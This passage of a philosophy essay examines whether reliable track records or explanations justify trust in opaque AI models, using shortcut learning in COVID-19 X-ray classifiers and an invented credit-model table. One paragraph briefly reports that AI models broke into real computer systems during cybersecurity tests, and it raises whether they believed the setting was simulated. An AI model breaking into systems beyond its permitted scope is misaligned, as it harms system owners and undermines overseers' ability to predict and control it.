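Inspection also cast doubt on the performance the networks kept when tested on images from Spain. In both collections, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, so a network that used positioning would have kept some of its accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. They didn't measure how much each shortcut contributed, so that conclusion is an inference. But they are right to warn more broadly that a model can pass a test at a new hospital by using the same shortcut as before.

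### Computational reliabilism

Some philosophers argue that people can be justified in trusting an opaque system without understanding it. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer understands the process. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations, calling it *computational reliabilism*. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI, arguing that an algorithm's reliability can justify believing its results even if nobody understands how it works.

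People still need some way to tell whether an algorithm is reliable. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe three types of *reliability indicator*:

- **Technical performance.** This includes accuracy and error rates, but also how well developers designed the system, handled its data and chose methods to validate it.
- **Scientific practice.** This concerns how scientific theories, principles and hypotheses enter the algorithm or its data.
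- **Acceptance after debate.** Other experts scrutinize the results, try to replicate them and argue about their limits, and regulators may require independent tests.

Their example of such a debate involves BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team using the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients. The debate changed what doctors could reasonably conclude from the system's output without anyone having to examine how the system produced it.

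Durán and Pozzi also argue that transparency leads to a regress. A tool that explains an algorithm might itself be biased or incomplete. Checking it with a second tool raises the same doubt about the second, so at some point people must accept a tool without a further check. This is close to the argument for collapse. But a similar regress threatens reliability indicators, since a validation test is useful only if it suits its purpose, and people need a reason to think it does.

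The indicators also involve more knowledge of the process than the phrase "black box" suggests. Anyone who asked where DeGrave and colleagues' training data came from would have learned that the positive and negative images had different sources, a strong reason for doubt even before anyone made a saliency map. Thorough reliabilists might have caught the problem without looking inside the network, but only by learning how its developers had trained it. This fits the argument that trusting a record requires some knowledge of the process, if "process" includes training as well as computation.

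Durán (2025) describes computational reliabilism as *externalist*, which means that a belief can be justified by facts the believer doesn't know. A strict externalist can reject the argument's conclusion and hold that a doctor's belief about a patient is justified if the algorithm is reliable for similar patients, even if the doctor has no idea why. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between two models with equally good records. Ferrario and Loi point out that computational reliabilists in practice ask for *tested* reliability, which people who reject externalism can also accept as a justification.

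### Objections and a reply

Durán and Pozzi acknowledge two problems. First, they define a reliable algorithm as one that gives outputs of scientific value more often than not, so a reliable medical system could still tell a patient with cancer that they are healthy. It is unclear whether doctors may keep relying on the system after that. Second, people rarely have every relevant indicator, so the few they do have can count for too much, which Durán and Pozzi call "the tyranny of the few". The early COVID-19 detectors illustrate this, because their accuracy on familiar data was excellent and few other indicators were available.

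Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, object that nobody knows how to judge when test evidence is sufficient and diverse. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity can make it harder to ensure that a medical model works in new settings. Grote compares reliabilism, tools that explain opaque models, and models that are readable by design, and considers the last the most promising.

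In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma reply to commentaries on their article and attribute some of the resistance to "a practice too deeply rooted in transparency". That may fairly describe some critics, but it doesn't answer the question about diversity. A hospital manager with no attachment to transparency would still need to know which other hospitals to test a model in.

Critics also worried that reliability might be necessary but not sufficient for trust. Durán and Jongsma had already accepted a related point in their original article, that reliable results alone don't justify a doctor in acting and people must still deliberate about what to do.

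Smart, James and colleagues (2020) develop this moral side in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*. They think most people are already reliabilists about machine learning without realizing it. In their view, reliability can justify a belief, but some high-stakes uses also require moral justification. This has to come from robust human procedures around the model, which they call a moral "wrapper".

Durán and Pozzi mention a network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. Even if that accuracy held for all defendants, a judge who sentenced people based on their facial features would violate their rights, because defendants are entitled to a certain kind of process, which a record of correct results can't provide.

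### Which record counts?

Reliabilism also faces the *generality problem*, which the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out in detail in 1998. Any process belongs to many types. Someone who looks out of a window and recognizes a maple tree is using eyesight, using eyesight in good light, and identifying a tree from its leaves. Each type has its own success rate. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when the process behind it is reliable, so they have to say which type's success rate counts.

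The same problem affects a model's record. Suppose a bank tests a credit model on 1,000 applications, then receives one from a self-employed person with audited accounts who applied in December. The officer could use any row of this table:

| Invented figures | Applications tested | Correct | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Self-employed | 50 | 30 | 60% |
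| Self-employed, audited accounts | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Self-employed, audited accounts, applied in December | 4 | 2 | 50% |

All four figures are correct, and all four groups include this applicant. The 95% is misleading for self-employed applicants because it mostly reflects the other 950 people. But always choosing the narrowest group doesn't work either, because two correct results out of four are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

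Most officers would probably take the audited accounts seriously and ignore the month. Audited accounts make an applicant's stated income more reliable, which should help a model that uses income, and there is no obvious reason for the month to matter. Their judgment is sensible, but it depends on beliefs about lending and about what the model uses, as well as on the table.

### Can finer data make the choice?

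A defender of the collapse thesis can reply that the bank only needs more data. This is partly right, since the bank found the 60% group just by sorting its results. It could also test 200 more December applications from self-employed people with audited accounts. If the model got 180 of them right, the officer could safely ignore the month.

Researchers can look for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test a set of X-rays for a particular shortcut. If a classifier can use that shortcut to tell positive images from negative ones, a diagnostic model could too. The method found shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

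But someone must first decide what to look for. With only 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are more than a million possible groups, so 1,000 test cases leave almost all of them empty. A computer can search for the groups with the most errors, but only by using facts that somebody recorded. A hospital's patient records probably wouldn't include the style of lettering on each X-ray.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes, in discussing shortcut learning, that collecting more cases doesn't necessarily help. Oh and Jin (2026) explain why in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Suppose that at every hospital available for testing, sick patients are always in one position for their X-rays and healthy patients in another. A model that detects disease and a model that detects position will then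 make identical predictions. Data from a new hospital will expose the shortcut if the pattern doesn't hold there, but otherwise won't help distinguish the models.

A single patient who was sick but positioned like a healthy person would show whether the model relies on the disease or on the position. The ordinary data contain no such patient, so researchers would have to edit an image to create one, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both methods require some knowledge of the disease or of how hospitals take X-rays. Neither strictly requires an explanation of the model, though an explanation could help researchers realize that position was worth testing.

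Oh and Jin say that no amount of validation can catch this case. That is true by definition, because they stipulate that the pattern holds everywhere anyone can test. Their case doesn't show how common such shortcuts are, and many probably fail somewhere, as the lettering did in Spain. We can therefore use finer data to choose between groups when someone has recorded the relevant facts, there are enough cases, and those facts don't always occur together.

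Some relevant facts may also be missing from any table of inputs and results. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Predicting a model's later behavior from such a break-in depends partly on whether the model believed its surroundings were simulated, and the break-in alone does not show this.

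### Explanations and the need for monitoring

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can justify a user in checking a system less. They consider explanations neither necessary nor sufficient for this, because developers can measure reliability by testing. In their view, nobody should treat an explainable model tested on limited data as more reliable than an unexplained model that has succeeded in many more, and more diverse, cases.

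The comparison is fair, but the word "diverse" brings back the problem of choosing groups. A thousand hospitals can differ in many respects and still lack the diversity that matters if they all position sick patients the same way. Ferrario and Loi's example of a doctor with good reason to stop checking fits this, because the doctor has discussed the system's internal logic in depth with the engineers, as well as using it many times and learning its patterns of error.

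One of their medical examples illustrates their view that explanations improve the pair of model and user, not the model itself. A dermatologist and an AI disagree about whether a patient has skin cancer. The AI is more accurate on average than doctors with this dermatologist's experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then shows that the AI relied on parts of the image far from the lesion, which gives the dermatologist a good reason to overrule the AI in this case.

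Because the dermatologist still monitors the AI, Ferrario and Loi draw the slightly odd conclusion that for patients to trust medical AI, they must trust at least some doctors *not* to trust it completely. They add that explanations may be especially useful as a sign of reliability here, because hospitals have much less test data on particular doctors working with AI than on the AI alone.

Understanding can also help people decide when to monitor a model. If a hospital knows its model is sensitive to lettering, it can test the model again after buying a new X-ray machine. If it knows only the model's good record, it may not realize that the new machine is a reason to check.

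### What a faithful explanation of a reliable model leaves open

Oh and Jin argue that a reliable record and a faithful explanation, even together, don't reveal how the world works. A reliable model's predictions match what happens, and a faithful explanation matches the model, but neither shows that the model reaches its predictions the way the world produces the outcomes.

They argue that this would be true even of a perfect model with a perfect explanation. Two models, like the bank's rule and table programs, could give the same correct predictions in every possible case but work differently, with only one mirroring the structure of the disease. Both could have faithful explanations. A scientist with just one of the models couldn't tell from its reliability and its explanation whether it mirrored that structure.

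Someone could try to avoid this by allowing only models whose structure follows known causes. Oh and Jin reply that knowledge of those causes then came from the scientist, not the model. They accept that explanations of reliable models can suggest hypotheses worth testing, and that people can rely on a model's predictions without knowing whether its structure matches the world's.

A loan officer could therefore have an accurate credit model and a faithful explanation of it, and still not know why people default. If the model gives a lot of weight to loan size, the reason might be that large loans cause defaults, or that people already in financial trouble ask for larger loans.

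It also limits intrinsic trust, which requires the model's reasoning to match the user's prior views about good reasoning. Those views must have some support apart from the model. Otherwise, a radiologist could conclude from an accurate network that the edges of an X-ray matter for diagnosis, and then trust the network because its reasoning matches that view. The saliency maps highlighted letters and lungs in the same way, but DeGrave and colleagues could recognize the lettering as a shortcut because they already knew what radiologists look for.

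### Whether the dependence is a vicious circle

Explanations of opaque models usually need support from behavioral tests. Applying a behavioral record to new cases, in turn, usually requires assumptions about the process that produced it. But a person can understand a three-line decision tree without seeing a record of its behavior, and a bank can estimate a model's average accuracy from a random sample of cases without an explanation. Most decisions about large models fall between these extremes.

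Mutual dependence would be viciously circular if a claim supported itself. That didn't happen in the X-ray study, because each step used evidence that the previous one hadn't supplied. The drop in performance led the researchers to inspect the networks, the saliency maps suggested that the letters mattered, and swapping the letters could have shown that they didn't. The result then gave people a reason to doubt the networks at hospitals where nobody had tested them.

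Scientists have often worked this way. Checking that the mercury in a thermometer expands evenly as it warms seems to require a thermometer one already trusts. In the 1840s, the physicist Victor Regnault made progress by comparing many thermometers with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. Regnault didn't have to assume that any of them was correct, and any of them could have failed the comparison.

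As with the proof checkers, agreement between methods is good evidence only if they don't share faults. Schuster and Boge quote the biologist Richard Levins's remark that "truth is the intersection of independent lies", but warn that several explanation tools can agree and all be wrong. They therefore want each tool to give consistent results across related cases before its agreement with other tools counts as support.

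A bank could easily end up reasoning in a circle if it uses its model's rationales to decide what to test, then uses the results to decide whether to trust the rationales. Suppose the rationales never mention postcodes, so the bank doesn't sort the model's errors by postcode. The tests it does run go well, which makes the rationales seem trustworthy, but those tests wouldn't reveal whether postcodes were driving some of the scores. The bank could break the circle by also testing some of the factors that the rationales suggest are irrelevant.
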